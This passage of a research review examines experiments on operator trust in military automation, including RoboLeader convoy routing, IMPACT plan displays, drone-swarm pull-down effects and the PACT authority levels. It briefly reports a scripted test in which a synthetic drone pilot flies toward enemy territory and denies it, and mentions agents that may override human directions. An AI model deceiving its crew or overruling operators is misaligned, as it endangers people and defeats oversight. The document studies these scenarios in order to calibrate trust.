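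Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, reported two RoboLeader experiments, each with 60 participants recruited through the University of Central Florida. The average age was 21. Participants supervised a convoy of a crewed vehicle, a ground robot and a drone on three half-hour missions through a simulated town. Icons on a map marked possible dangers along the route, such as dense fog or a roadside bomb, and text messages from command confirmed that a danger was real or announced that it had passed. Whenever the convoy approached a marked location, RoboLeader recommended a detour, which the participant accepted or refused. Meanwhile, the participant searched camera feeds for hostile people and answered command's questions.

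RoboLeader followed a script in which two of its six recommendations per mission were wrong, so it was right 66% of the time. Participants could detect the wrong recommendations without any explanation from the agent, because two of the 12 updates that command sent in each mission gave them reason to reject them. They had to notice those two updates among messages meant for other units.

The researchers assigned 20 participants to each of three displays. In the no-reason group, RoboLeader only recommended a change of route. In the reason group, it also named the danger. In the dated-reason group, it named the danger and gave the number of hours since it had received the report of it.

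Wright and colleagues counted how many wrong recommendations each participant accepted and called this complacent behaviour. The count measured misuse regardless of its cause, and "complacent" is a doubtful label for it. The agent was wrong a third of the time, and a participant might have accepted a bad detour only because she had missed a message while watching the cameras.

On average, the no-reason group accepted 3.25 of the six wrong recommendations, the reason group 1.14 and the dated-reason group 2.65. The reason group did significantly better than either of the others. The no-reason average is close to the three expected from random choices, but few participants in that group seemed to choose at random. Six of the 20 accepted every wrong recommendation, and only two accepted none.

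The reason gave participants little new information, since the map icon already showed the type of danger. It probably helped because they saw the word "fog" just when they had to decide, which made it easier to remember that command had reported the fog gone.

The reason group also gave RoboLeader the lowest trust ratings, averaging 54.4 on a scale from 12 to 84, against 61.6 in the dated-reason group and 58.6 in the no-reason group. Only the difference between the reason and dated-reason groups was statistically significant. A laboratory that chose the display with the highest trust score would have picked the dated reason, and its operators would have accepted more than twice as many bad detours as with the undated reason.

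The claim that some reasoning reduces complacency and that more can bring it back comes from this experiment. The first half is well supported within the experiment. The second half depends entirely on the number of hours since the report, which participants had not been told how to use. They could have taken a six-hour-old report of fog to mean that the fog had lifted, that RoboLeader was generally out of date, or nothing much. Wright and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and think it led participants to defer to the agent. If so, the experiment shows a problem with unexplained data more than with explanation.

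### The same convoy with a fuller map

The second RoboLeader experiment gave participants icons for the alternative route as well as the current one. RoboLeader's explanations were also longer, listing every event and how the agent had weighed it. The three groups accepted 1.00, 0.90 and 1.50 wrong recommendations, and the differences were not significant. The experiment therefore did not repeat the pattern of the earlier one, although the dated-reason group again did worse than the reason group.

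Wright and colleagues compared how often the two groups given no reasons accepted wrong recommendations (3.25 against about 1). They took the drop as strong evidence that knowledge of the surroundings reduces complacency even when an agent gives no reasons. Their figures for the opposite mistake, rejecting correct recommendations, make this doubtful.

| | Sparse map, no reason | Sparse map, reason | Sparse map, dated reason | Full map, no reason | Full map, reason | Full map, dated reason |
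|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Right recommendations refused (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Correct decisions (of 18) | 14.10 | 15.70 | 14.70 | 13.20 | 13.30 | 13.40 |
| Trust rating (12 to 84) | 58.55 | 54.40 | 61.60 | 50.95 | 51.75 | 52.00 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

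The bottom row applies the d′ formula to each group's averages, which is cruder than calculating it for each participant. Participants with the full map refused more bad detours, but they also refused about four times as many good ones. Without a reason from the agent, they were hardly better at telling good detours from bad than participants with the sparse map (d′ of 1.5 against 1.4), but they were more reluctant to accept any detour. The full map reduced misuse but increased disuse, and the number of correct decisions fell slightly. A participant who accepted everything unread would have matched the agent's own record of 12 correct decisions, and the full-map groups each beat that by little more than one.

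The comparison has weaknesses, since the two experiments used different people and icons on both routes probably made the task harder by forcing participants to weigh one danger against another. The groups of 20 were also small. The researchers calculated that 60 participants gave them an 83% chance of detecting a medium-to-large effect, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit of reasoning in the full-map experiment.

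Wright and colleagues also treated short decision times as a sign of complacency, but the times are hard to interpret. In the sparse-map experiment, the reason group took 6.1 seconds when it accepted wrong recommendations and the no-reason group took 8.0, so by this standard the reason group was more complacent, even though it made the best decisions. One table gives the no-reason group's average time over all wrong recommendations as 3.8 seconds, which can't be right because the same table gives 7.5 seconds when the group rejected them and 8.0 when it accepted them. A later table gives the overall average as 7.6 seconds.

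More explanation may have made participants worse at spotting targets. With the full map, the dated-reason group spotted 40 hostile targets on the camera feeds and the reason group 48, a difference of borderline significance. Personality also mattered only in that experiment. Participants who scored high on a questionnaire about complacent attitudes to automation, which is meant to find people who trust machines too readily, made worse route decisions. Oddly, this was partly because they refused good recommendations, and they trusted RoboLeader less.

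### IMPACT

The main IMPACT experiment, which Mercado and colleagues published in 2015 and 2016, had more favourable results for extra information. Bhaskara (2017) summarises them in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. Participants received a mission and a few intelligence messages, some of them irrelevant, and then chose between Plan A, which the agent recommended, and Plan B. A good choice depended on factors such as each vehicle's speed, sensor coverage and capabilities.

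The simplest display showed only the plan, such as which boat would search which sector. A fuller display added the agent's reasoning, in a text box and in a wheel whose wedges showed how much each factor counted. The fullest display also showed the agent's uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

| | Plan only | Plan and reasoning | Plan, reasoning and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
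| Right recommendations accepted | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

The plan-only percentages are derived from the gains Bhaskara reports, and the d′ values are calculated from the percentages. Showing the agent's reasoning helped participants accept good plans and reject bad ones. Adding uncertainty information barely increased their acceptance of good plans but raised their rejection of bad ones by 14 percentage points. Unlike RoboLeader's full map, the uncertainty information did not make people reject more good suggestions along with the bad ones.

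Participants took no longer to decide with the fuller displays and did not report a higher workload. On a version of the Jian scale, they trusted the agent's decisions more with the fullest display than with the plan alone. They had also become better at rejecting the agent's mistakes, so the rise in trust seems compatible with better calibration. Their trust in how the agent analysed information did not change, as Mercado and colleagues had expected, because the explanations were always accurate even when the recommendation was wrong.

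Because the explanations in the IMPACT experiment were always true, participants could do well by learning to check the agent's recommendations against them. An explanation that contained the same mistake as the plan would not allow this check, and it might make the mistake more persuasive. The experiment did not test how participants would cope with such explanations.

In 2016, Stowers and colleagues published another IMPACT experiment, which left out the plan-only display. All participants saw the agent's reasoning. Some conditions also showed how well the agent expected each plan to succeed, and some of those added its uncertainties and the assumptions it had made to proceed. Participants accepted correct recommendations most often when the display included uncertainty and least often when it showed only reasoning. However, they rated the display with uncertainty as the least usable. According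 to Bhaskara, the researchers did not report statistical tests for these differences, so the results may be due to chance.

### The Autonomous Squad Member

The Pentagon's Autonomy Research Pilot Initiative funded the Autonomous Squad Member project. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) reported an early experiment in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*. They tested 45 college students, 15 with each of three displays. The robot was an icon that moved along a preset path on a map, and each student played a soldier who had to keep the squad informed of what the robot was doing.

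The simplest display had four icons showing the robot's sensing, battery, mechanical condition and communications. Each icon turned yellow or red as that resource ran down. A second display added zones where shelling, radio conditions or terrain would hinder or help the robot. The most detailed display also showed the resources the robot was predicted to have left at the end of its route, and drew uncertain zones more faintly. The students answered eight questions about the robot over six scenarios, answering each question 18 times.

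The displays had very little effect on situation awareness. On the four questions that Boyce and colleagues analysed across all the groups, the average scores were 78% with the simplest display, 78% with zones and 76% with the richest. They found a difference between the groups in a combined statistical test, but none on any single question. In their abstract, they report no significant differences in situation awareness, but a few lines later they mention the potential of such displays to improve it.

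Students with the simplest display did far worse only on questions whose answers were not on their screens. For example, they scored 31% when asked why the robot had lost resources, against 86% and 79% for the other groups. The researchers rightly kept such questions out of the main comparison, because a gap of that kind shows only that people can read a display, which is necessary but far from sufficient for situation awareness.

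The evidence that seeing the zones increased trust was also weak. On a modified Jian scale, average trust rose from 57.2 to 60.7 among students who saw the zones and fell slightly in both other groups. This pattern was barely significant (p = 0.045), and no two groups differed significantly. A separate questionnaire on trust in robots showed no effect.

In 2016, Selkowitz and colleagues ran another experiment with the robot, comparing four levels of display. Bhaskara reports that participants who saw the robot's predicted outcomes understood its reasoning better, were better at anticipating what would happen next, and trusted the robot more than participants who saw only the reasoning. Showing uncertainty along with the predictions brought no further gain.

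The findings reported here for the project's final study come only from a US Army Research Laboratory press release, *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), which contains no participant numbers or scores. Participants watched simulated teams of soldiers and a robot go through a training course. The soldiers always reacted correctly to events, but the robot sometimes misread a situation and did the wrong thing. In some trials the robot also explained the reasoning behind its decisions.

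Participants who saw the robot make a mistake rated it as less reliable from then on, however much reasoning it had shown. Their ratings recovered slowly if it made no more mistakes, but these participants stayed less sure of their own assessments than those who had never seen an error. They also trusted the robot less and found it less likable, intelligent and safe. Showing more of the robot's logic raised trust only while the robot was collecting or filtering information.

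The laboratory's headline claim that reliability may matter more than reasoning goes further than this experiment supports. In every trial, the robot explained its actions, its reasons and the outcome it expected, so the experiment tested only the effect of adding more explanation. It can't show how much trust a robot that explained nothing would have lost by making the same mistake. Lower ratings after an error also don't show that transparency failed, because an error is a reason to trust the robot less. Whether participants lowered their ratings by the right amount depends on how often the robot erred, which the press release does not include.

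In the journal version, *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*, Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020) wrote that nobody had yet examined how transparency affects human performance when the agent is unreliable. This is hard to reconcile with experiments that two of them published in 2017, in which the agent, RoboLeader, was wrong a third of the time.

### Does more transparency help?

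Bhaskara compared five of these studies: the two IMPACT experiments, Selkowitz's experiment, RoboLeader, and a 2015 study by Wright and colleagues in which participants chose routes for a simulated team of soldiers on foot. In the 2015 study, explanations did not affect how efficiently participants used the team's resources until the researchers added a robot that needed fuel and battery power. Participants then used the least fuel when the display showed the agent's reasoning, more when it also predicted the resources each route would use, and the most when it showed neither. Battery use did not follow the same pattern.

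| Experiment | What the fullest display added | Quality of decisions | Trust | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLeader, sparse map | Age of the agent's information | Best with a plain reason | Lowest with a plain reason | Wright and colleagues |
| RoboLeader, full map | Age of the agent's information | No clear difference | No clear difference | Wright and colleagues |
| IMPACT, 2015–16 | Uncertainty | Best with uncertainty | Highest with uncertainty | Bhaskara |
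| IMPACT, 2016 | Uncertainty | Apparently best with uncertainty, without statistical tests | Not among the reported results | Bhaskara |
| Routes for a team on foot, 2015 | Predicted use of resources | Least fuel used with reasoning alone | Not among the reported results | Bhaskara |
| Autonomous Squad Member, 2015 | Predictions and uncertainty | Not measured | Rose only with zones | Boyce and colleagues |
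| Autonomous Squad Member, 2016 | Uncertainty | Not measured | Highest with predictions | Bhaskara |
| Autonomous Squad Member, 2019 | The robot's underlying logic | Not measured | Lower after an error at every level | US Army Research Laboratory (press release) |

Across the experiments, telling operators why an agent recommended something generally helped them, or at least did no harm. Workload ratings hardly changed with the amount of explanation, and people generally took no longer to decide. The exceptions on decision time were the full-map RoboLeader experiment, where groups with explanations were slightly slower, and the later part of the 2015 route study, where participants spent longer at each checkpoint.

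The disagreement is over what happens when designers add more information to the display. Bhaskara's explanation is that too much of it may overwhelm the operator. In the sparse-map RoboLeader experiment, however, operators with the fullest displays felt, if anything, less busy. The dated-reason group gave average ratings of 46 for time pressure and 34 for frustration, against 62 and 49 in the reason group. These differences did not reach the strict threshold that the researchers had set for testing six ratings at once, but they are the opposite of what overload alone would produce.

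A better explanation is that the experiments added different kinds of information. IMPACT described in words what information the agent lacked and, in the 2016 version, its assumptions as well. An operator can act on these details, for instance by rejecting a plan that depends on the fog lifting. RoboLeader gave a number of hours without explaining what it implied. None of the five studies directly compared the two kinds of information, so this explanation remains a guess, though a fairly simple experiment could test it.

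Some of the apparent conflicts between findings are also weaker than they seem. Selkowitz's experiment does not show that uncertainty information lowered trust, because participants who saw it did not differ significantly in trust from any other group, including the group with the highest trust. Bhaskara nevertheless writes that it lowered trust, and contrasts this with IMPACT, where it raised trust.

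Trust ratings moved in different directions across the experiments. In the sparse-map RoboLeader experiment, participants made their best decisions when the agent gave a plain reason, but this was also when they rated their trust lowest. In the 2015–16 IMPACT experiment, both decisions and trust ratings were best with the fullest display. In the threat-classification experiment that Wright, Fiore and colleagues reanalysed in 2024, trust was lower when the agent left out part of its reasoning. As the SAT model's developers said at the outset, an explanation can raise or lower trust depending on what it reveals about the agent. Designers therefore have good reason to choose between displays by counting how often users rightly and wrongly accept the agent's recommendations, and to treat trust scores as secondary.

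The studies that agree are not independent of each other. Jessie Chen, who led the development of the SAT model, co-authored at least three of the five studies Bhaskara reviewed, and the RoboLeader results in the review come from the same work as the 2017 report. The studies mostly measured decisions, and Bhaskara points out that almost none checked whether transparency gave operators a more accurate picture of how the agent behaves. Bhaskara counted only Selkowitz's experiment as a test of situation awareness, but the full RoboLeader report also includes one, and its results give the theory little support. With the sparse map, explanation made no significant difference to how well participants understood events, although those who saw time-stamped reasons were more aware of what was around them. With the full map, explanation made no significant difference at any level of situation awareness.

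### Students, scripts and short sessions

Participants in the RoboLeader experiments and the early Autonomous Squad Member experiment came from a university recruitment system and usually received $15 an hour or, for RoboLeader, course credit. They faced no consequences if they sent the convoy into an ambush. Five people who signed up for RoboLeader fell asleep and had to leave. A soldier with convoy experience might make better use of a six-hour-old report than a student who has just learned the map symbols. She might also pay less attention to the agent because she has her own view of the route. The experiments can't show which effect would be larger.

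Scripts let the researchers show every participant the same mistakes, which made for clean comparisons between displays. But a scripted agent fails only in ways its designers have thought of. Participants could correct every wrong recommendation from RoboLeader by remembering what command had said, and anyone who worked this out had solved the task. Real agents also fail in ways that messages from command won't reveal.

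The sessions were too short to produce the complacency that most worries the military. A RoboLeader participant had about 90 minutes of training and another 90 minutes of missions, and received 18 recommendations, six of them wrong. An operator who has worked for months with a system that rarely errs has much more reason to stop checking it, and may also stop noticing displays that keep a student alert for an afternoon.

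Time pressure was also mild. Operators working with RoboLeader had 15 seconds to acknowledge a recommendation, after which the simulation paused until they had decided. Chen and colleagues suggested that operators under time pressure don't need the agent's reasoning, but nobody had tested this when Bhaskara reviewed the research in 2017. An office writing requirements for a vehicle under fire would most need to know whether it is true.

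## Laboratory experiments with robots, swarms and synthetic teammates

The Army's simulator experiments focused on what an agent knew and how it reasoned. Psychologists at AFRL also asked whether people judge a machine by its apparent motives, as they judge one another. Mayer and colleagues, whose definition of trust the laboratory had adopted, held that people deciding whether to trust someone look for ability, benevolence (concern for the truster's interests) and integrity (adherence to principles the truster accepts). A machine has no motives, but designers can make it act or describe itself as if it did, and operators may respond to that.

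### Stated intent and supportive messages

In his 2015 briefing, Lyons said a robot should make clear its "social intent", along with its task and its analytics. Social intent is how the robot intends to act toward the people around it. It matters most for a guard robot, which may have to use force.

*Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021) varied a security robot's reliability and stated intent, then measured participants' trust, their view of the robot's trustworthiness and their willingness to endorse its use. *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent* (Lyons, Jessup and Vo, 2024) extended this work with 340 participants, varying the robot's benevolence and how much authority it had to make decisions.

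For *The Role of Individual Differences as Predictors of Trust*, 316 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk watched a two-minute video of a robot instead of working with one. In the video, the robot met three of the researchers' accomplices and used a non-lethal device on one of them. The viewers then rated their trust and said whether they would want such robots in public and military settings. The researchers tested whether personality and a belief that automation is nearly perfect predicted the answers. *Trust in the Danger Zone* (Lin, Panganiban and colleagues, 2022) also examined how people differ, in this case in their confidence in a robot's threat assessments.

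Video studies can measure public acceptance of armed robots but not whether people rely on a robot too much or too little, because the viewers don't depend on it. A robot's stated intent can also easily be false, since a robot with a faulty sensor can display the same reassuring message as a working one. The message helps operators calibrate their trust only if it is true and relevant to what the robot does next.

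AFRL also made videos for troops. Stars and Stripes' *Air Force lab wants to find out* describes ten videos of a robot that behaves independently and in unexpected ways. The researchers planned to show them to focus groups and use the reactions to design future systems, possibly including the prototype combat drone Skyborg. April Rose Panganiban, another AFRL psychologist, applied the idea of benevolence to a simulated loyal wingman, a drone that flies with a crewed fighter, by having it send the pilot supportive messages. A pilot may prefer flying with such a drone and still be no better at noticing when it is wrong, so a test of the messages has to include some of the drone's mistakes.

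### Failures of ability, integrity and benevolence

*Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions* (Alarcon, 2021) describes AFRL experiments on what happens when a partner lets people down. Two theories predict different results. The "computers as social actors" theory of Clifford Nass and colleagues holds that people unthinkingly apply social rules to machines, so they should lose trust in a robot and a person alike. The unique-agent hypothesis holds that people have separate expectations of machines. Combined with the perfect automation schema, it implies that a failure should reduce trust in a robot more than trust in a person.

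Participants played the banker in a game, and a partner played the runner. They started with $50 in the laboratory or $25 online, and in each of five rounds they lent the runner between $1 and $7. The runner collected boxes in a virtual maze and sent money back. The researchers had recorded all the runner's moves in advance, so neither the "human" nor the "robot" runner made any decisions during the game.

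In most of the experiments, the runner kept its promises for two rounds, failed in the third and fourth, and behaved well again in the fifth. It always returned half the loan when it failed, but the reason varied:

- In an ability failure, it ran into buildings and searched areas that had no boxes.
- In an integrity failure, it played as well as before but kept most of the money it had promised to return.
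- In a benevolence failure, it collected mainly red boxes, whose value only the runner could keep.

Every kind of failure cost the banker the same, so differences in trust had to come from what the banker concluded about the runner. In total, 204 people took part in the laboratory and 953 online.

In the first experiment, the runner returned less than it had promised. Its loans shrank and its trustworthiness ratings fell over time, with no significant difference between human and robot partners. An online experiment with human partners then compared failures of ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability failures damaged trust the most, and the other two did not differ from each other.

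The laboratory comparison of ability, benevolence and integrity failures gave some support to the unique-agent hypothesis. The robot's rated trustworthiness fell more than the human's after ability and benevolence failures, but not after integrity failures. Despite the difference in ratings, participants reduced their loans to robot and human partners equally. When the researchers repeated the comparison online, ability failures lowered the human's rated trustworthiness more than the robot's. Alarcon still concludes that people are biased against robots, but the evidence for that is mixed.

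Participants who scored high on all-or-none thinking judged the robot less benevolent after a failure. This finding fits earlier work better, since Merritt's studies also found that all-or-none thinking made a difference.

Alarcon advises engineers to display a system's benevolence even when it errs, because loans fell much faster after ability failures than after benevolence failures. Such a display would help operators who overreact to a single mistake, but it would encourage misuse if the mistake was an early sign of a failing sensor. The game can't show which outcome is more likely, because the runner always recovered in the last round.

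### One unreliable drone among several

When one machine is faulty, an operator who supervises several may trust the others less. Researchers call this the pull-down effect, or contagion effect. In a 2010 study, Keller and Rice found that a single unreliable aid reduced people's trust in similar aids that worked properly. They described operators who judge the whole group together as having system-wide trust. Operators who judge each machine on its own record have component-specific trust, which is better calibrated if the machines differ.

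In *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, Shaw (2022) tested the effect with drones, funded by a grant from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research that ran from 2015 to 2019. At George Mason University, 161 students each supervised four simulated drones that flew to targets by themselves. For each target, a simulated recognition program labelled a vehicle as enemy or friendly, and the student could accept the label or look at the photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. In some groups all four drones were always right, and in others one was right only 70% of the time. Half the students knew each drone's accuracy in advance and received feedback after every answer.

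Without this information, participants who had a faulty drone rated all four drones about equally and checked their labels about equally often. With it, their ratings came closer to each drone's actual reliability, but they identified targets only slightly better, and the pull-down effect did not disappear. Shaw's summary presents the information as a way to prevent over-trust, but the evidence for this is much stronger in participants' ratings than in their decisions.

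The effect matters because checking only the faulty drone saves time. If each of the four drones labels 25 targets, an operator who checks every label spends up to 250 seconds looking at photographs. One who checks only the faulty drone's labels spends up to about 63 seconds and misses no errors, because the other three drones make none. In combat, however, nobody can tell an operator that a drone will always be right.

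AFRL then ran an experiment with fighter pilots, which Mator and Piper described in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems* while data collection was still under way. Pilots flew six scenarios with four drones in an immersive cockpit simulator. In four of the scenarios, one drone made a scripted error, such as lagging behind in formation, and then corrected itself. The pilot had 20 seconds to report the error before an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. At the end of each scenario, the pilot chose one drone to strike a valuable ground target. The researchers mixed two kinds of drone, called Snake and Lion, in some formations to see whether this helped pilots judge them separately.

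*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) reports the results, which Lyons, Mator and colleagues published as *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?* The 13 pilots, some active and some retired, did not trust the reliable drones significantly less when another drone had made an error. The unreliable drone required more mental effort from the pilots than the reliable ones. Mixing the two kinds of drone made no significant difference. Lyons suggested this may be because the scenario gave pilots little reason to care about the mix.

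The researchers take the result as a sign that experienced operators can judge each machine separately. Expertise is a plausible explanation, but the experiment had no novices for comparison. The pilots also always learned which drone had failed, either by seeing it or from the air battle manager. Shaw's students got better at rating drones separately when they had comparable information, so the difference between the two studies may have little to do with flying experience. With 13 pilots, the researchers could also have missed a moderate pull-down effect. Lyons told Dolan that it was one study with a small sample and needed replication.

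Neither experiment used a swarm in the strict sense, in which each machine coordinates its movements with its nearest neighbours. An operator watching 100 such machines might see that the group was moving oddly but not which machines were at fault, which would make component-specific trust almost impossible.

### Raising the stakes

AFRL's definition of trust depends on vulnerability, but laboratory participants seldom have anything to lose. Shaw's team gave 30 people $50 each before a simulated air defence mission. Participants who scored below a set standard lost $10 in one group and $40 in the other. Each participant defended one zone with four drones, while an automated partner defended a neighbouring zone with four more. Participants could also destroy enemies in the partner's zone, and the researchers counted this as a sign of low trust.

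People who stood to lose $40 intervened more often. Fewer enemies got through to the no-fly zone in that group, which Shaw describes as better performance, but its scores were not significantly higher. The scoring rules explain how both can be true. An enemy of the more valuable type earned 50 points if the partner destroyed it and only 30 if the participant did so in the partner's zone. If it got through, the team lost 30. Letting the partner handle it was therefore worth, on average,

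50p − 30(1 − p) = 80p − 30

points, where p is the partner's chance of success. Intervening successfully was worth 30. The two are equal when p is 0.75, and the rules for the less valuable enemies give the same figure.

A participant who was sure of hitting the enemy, and had nothing to do in her own zone, should therefore have left the enemy to any partner that succeeded more than 75% of the time. Shaw concludes that people under high risk may rely too little on automation and give themselves unnecessary work. That follows only if the partner succeeded that often, and the report does not give its success rate. Losing $40 of somebody else's money is also a weak substitute for losing an aircraft, though participants in most laboratory studies have less at stake.

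### A synthetic pilot in a three-member crew

A second group of researchers studied software that served as a full crew member. In their simulator, modelled on the ground control station of the Air Force's Predator drone, three people normally photographed targets together, communicating by text message. The navigator sent the pilot a flight plan with the altitude and airspeed for each target. The pilot flew the aircraft and negotiated them with the photographer, who then reported whether the picture was good.

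In one trial, the pilot was a real autonomous system, a cognitive model that simulates human thinking. McNeese, Demir and colleagues reported in *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* that crews with the synthetic pilot performed as well as all-human crews but communicated and coordinated less well. The software understood only a restricted form of English. A human pilot might guess from the conversation that the photographer had her picture and move on, but software that doesn't anticipate this has to wait to be told. Performance scores can fail to show this weakness as long as the mission goes to plan.

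In a study presented in 2019, McNeese and colleagues replaced the software with an experimenter in another room. The 44 participants, in 22 crews, believed that the pilot was synthetic. The experimenter used a similarly limited vocabulary, and participants used templates of permitted phrases. Each crew flew ten missions of up to 40 minutes over two sessions, one or two weeks apart. The researchers introduced faults in the displays and made the pilot misunderstand messages or fail to anticipate what the crew needed. In the last ten minutes of the final mission, they simulated a cyber-attack in which the pilot headed for enemy territory and denied doing so.

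The worst-performing crews trusted the pilot least, and trust in the pilot fell over time in both strong and weak crews. Low- and medium-performing crews also reported lower trust in their human teammates. McNeese and colleagues describe trust as related to performance, but distrust of the pilot may have been either a cause or a result of poor performance.

A simpler explanation for the decline over time is the attack. The researchers measured trust after the fourth mission and again after the tenth, just after the pilot had flown towards enemy territory and lied about it. A well-calibrated crew would have trusted the pilot less after that. The two measurements can't separate the effect of the attack from a gradual loss of trust through working with a limited partner.

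### Recording trust in real time

Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, tested their real-time trust rating on 28 adults, who used four or eight drones to search a simulated Houston for tornado survivors. Eleven had served in the military and five had operated drones. The system suggested flight paths, alternating between good and poor ones every three minutes. Participants pressed a key to raise, keep or lower their trust rating on a five-point scale, and a prompt appeared after 30 seconds without a report.

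Participants accepted suggestions unread more often when their latest rating was high, but this finding rests on very few cases. They read 81% of the 841 sets of suggestions before deciding and accepted only 23 sets unread. The ratings were not meaningfully related to mission success. Participants often ignored the prompt until a researcher reminded them aloud, which is a problem for a method meant to be unobtrusive. An eye tracker and a wristband recorded pupil size, heart rate and skin responses during the missions, but the 2023 paper leaves out the analysis.

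Scielzo and Lin (2025) used the same rating in an F-16 simulator for *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, which was funded by the training company CAE USA instead of the Air Force. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience directed four simulated drones against enemy air defences. The system gave a confidence score for whether each radar signal came from a real target or a decoy, and the researchers controlled whether the score was right. Average trust, weighted towards ratings made soon after feedback, was 3.82 out of 5 in missions with mostly accurate advice and 2.37 in the others. Participants learned after each decision whether they had been right, which gave them a far better basis for adjusting their trust than a pilot would have in combat.

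The simulator's metal shell interfered with the wireless wristband used for the physiological measurements, and an error by the researchers limited the usable data to the pilots. Scielzo and Lin compared heart rates within 30 seconds of these reports with heart rates at other times. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, at about 0.07 of a standard deviation, and it shows only that heart rate responds to news about a decision, good or bad. Like their predecessors, they found no significant correlation between the real-time ratings and performance, although a trust questionnaire after each mission did correlate with performance.

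### Is a machine a teammate?

Much of this research assumes operators should come to see a machine as a partner. McNeese and colleagues argue that an autonomous agent with its own expertise and authority to act works with people as a peer, not as a subordinate. Victoria Groom and Nass had objected in 2007 that machines can't do what makes someone a teammate, such as sharing goals and a mental model of the task, or trusting in return. Shaw replies that the objection predates much of the technology, and cites systems that share a team's goals and may even disregard a person's directions that conflict with a higher goal. That example doesn't settle the matter, because an operator whose drone may overrule her needs to know exactly when it will, and she can't learn that from its being called a teammate.

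Shaw's group tested the effect of the word "teammate" on 60 participants, who played a game that the US Navy uses to teach ship defence against missiles. Participants believed that their partner was either a person or an autonomous system. The researchers described the partner to half of them as a teammate and to the rest as a tool that they could direct or bypass. The teammate description raised ratings on six of ten measures, including trust, cohesion and shared goals, but made no difference to performance.

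The friendlier description raised trust without making the partner more reliable. It might help people who trust machines too little, as Shaw's students did with their perfect drones, but an operator who already trusted a poor system too much would be worse off. The experiment did not test whether people who thought of their partner as a teammate accepted more of its mistakes.

A further experiment, also with 60 people, tested the effect of preparation instead of the label. Before the game, half the participants completed a formal exercise in setting goals and clarifying roles, while the others played a cooperative version of Tetris with their partner. The formal exercise raised nine of the ten ratings and improved scores. Shaw writes that people with an autonomous partner outscored those with a human one, but a note under the results table gives the opposite result.

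Shaw attributes the improvement to better social relations, but the exercise may have worked simply because it made participants settle who was responsible for what before the missiles arrived. An operator can do that even with a machine she regards as a tool.

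## Simulator trials of delegating authority to machines

In the approach British researchers developed for combat aircraft, the pilot decides before take-off how much the machine may do alone on each task, and when that may change. American researchers concentrated on how an operator gives an order. In their method, play-calling, the operator names a plan that she knows and that is programmed into the machine, which then fills in the details.

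### The Cognitive Cockpit

The British approach grew out of work on pilots who black out in hard turns or become disoriented in cloud, where they may feel level while diving. From the late 1980s, researchers considered a "safety net" that would fly the aircraft until the pilot recovered. In *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, a paper for a NATO symposium in April 2002, Taylor, Brown and Dickson recall that operators gave the idea only guarded support. The operators doubted that it would be reliable or tactically useful, and were reluctant to let a machine override the pilot.

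The Ministry of Defence's Cognitive Cockpit project therefore looked for ways to help pilots while leaving them in charge. It ran for three years at Farnborough, in the agency that preceded Dstl and QinetiQ. The prototype had three parts. The first tracked the aircraft, weather, terrain and threats, and recommended actions. The second estimated how alert or overloaded the pilot was from brain activity, heart rate, gaze and use of the controls. The third compared this information with the mission plan, then adjusted the displays and the division of tasks.

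The researchers demonstrated the prototype to the ministry in March 2001. In the scenario, a threat appeared suddenly during a busy mission, and the software advised on countermeasures and a new route. Taylor and colleagues concluded that the approach was feasible. The advice came from working software, but a demonstration shows only that the parts run together. Testing whether such a system helps pilots requires comparing them with pilots who fly without it.

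### The PACT levels

The project's scheme for sharing authority is called Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks (PACT). Four of its six levels are named after British Army terms for the support one unit gives another.

| Level | Name | What the computer does | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Automatic | Acts alone | Can interrupt |
| 4 | Direct support | Announces an action and takes it unless the pilot objects | Can revoke the action |
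| 3 | In support | Gives advice, and acts on it if the pilot agrees | Accepts the advice and authorises the action |
| 2 | Advisory | Gives advice | Decides whether to accept it |
| 1 | At call | Gives advice only on request | Keeps full authority |
| 0 | Commanded | Nothing | Keeps full authority |

For each task, the pilot and the computer have a "contract", a word that Taylor and colleagues borrowed from air defence crews. The contract sets the task's level and the conditions under which the level may change. In the prototype, the release of chaff (material that confuses enemy radar) started at level 5. If less than 30% of the chaff remained, the level could drop to 4, 2 or 0, but not to 3 or 1. The computer could therefore use chaff freely while there was plenty, and the pilot could regain some control over its release when it ran short.

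Pilots can keep their default levels of machine authority or choose new ones when planning the mission. In flight, they can change levels by voice, touch screen or buttons on the throttle and stick. The computer can also change them, but only under rules the pilot has agreed to. A good contract between pilot and machine in effect sets out calibrated trust in advance, giving the machine more freedom in situations where the pilot expects it to do well. However, it covers only the situations that someone anticipated before the flight.

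The difference between levels 3 and 4 is especially important because it determines what the computer does when the pilot doesn't respond. Suppose the computer proposes 100 actions, of which 90 are right. A busy pilot has time to check a representative half and judges all of those correctly. At level 3, the computer takes the 45 right actions she approves and misses the 45 she had no time to check. At level 4, it takes all 90 right actions, but also five wrong ones she didn't check. Level 4 is probably better for chaff, since a wasted release does little harm. For a missile aimed at an aircraft that might be friendly, five wrong actions could be much worse than 45 missed ones.

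The level also affects what researchers can learn about reliance. At level 3, every approval is a recorded decision to follow the machine's advice, but at level 4 a pilot who does nothing may agree with the action or may not have noticed the message.

### Applying PACT to disoriented pilots

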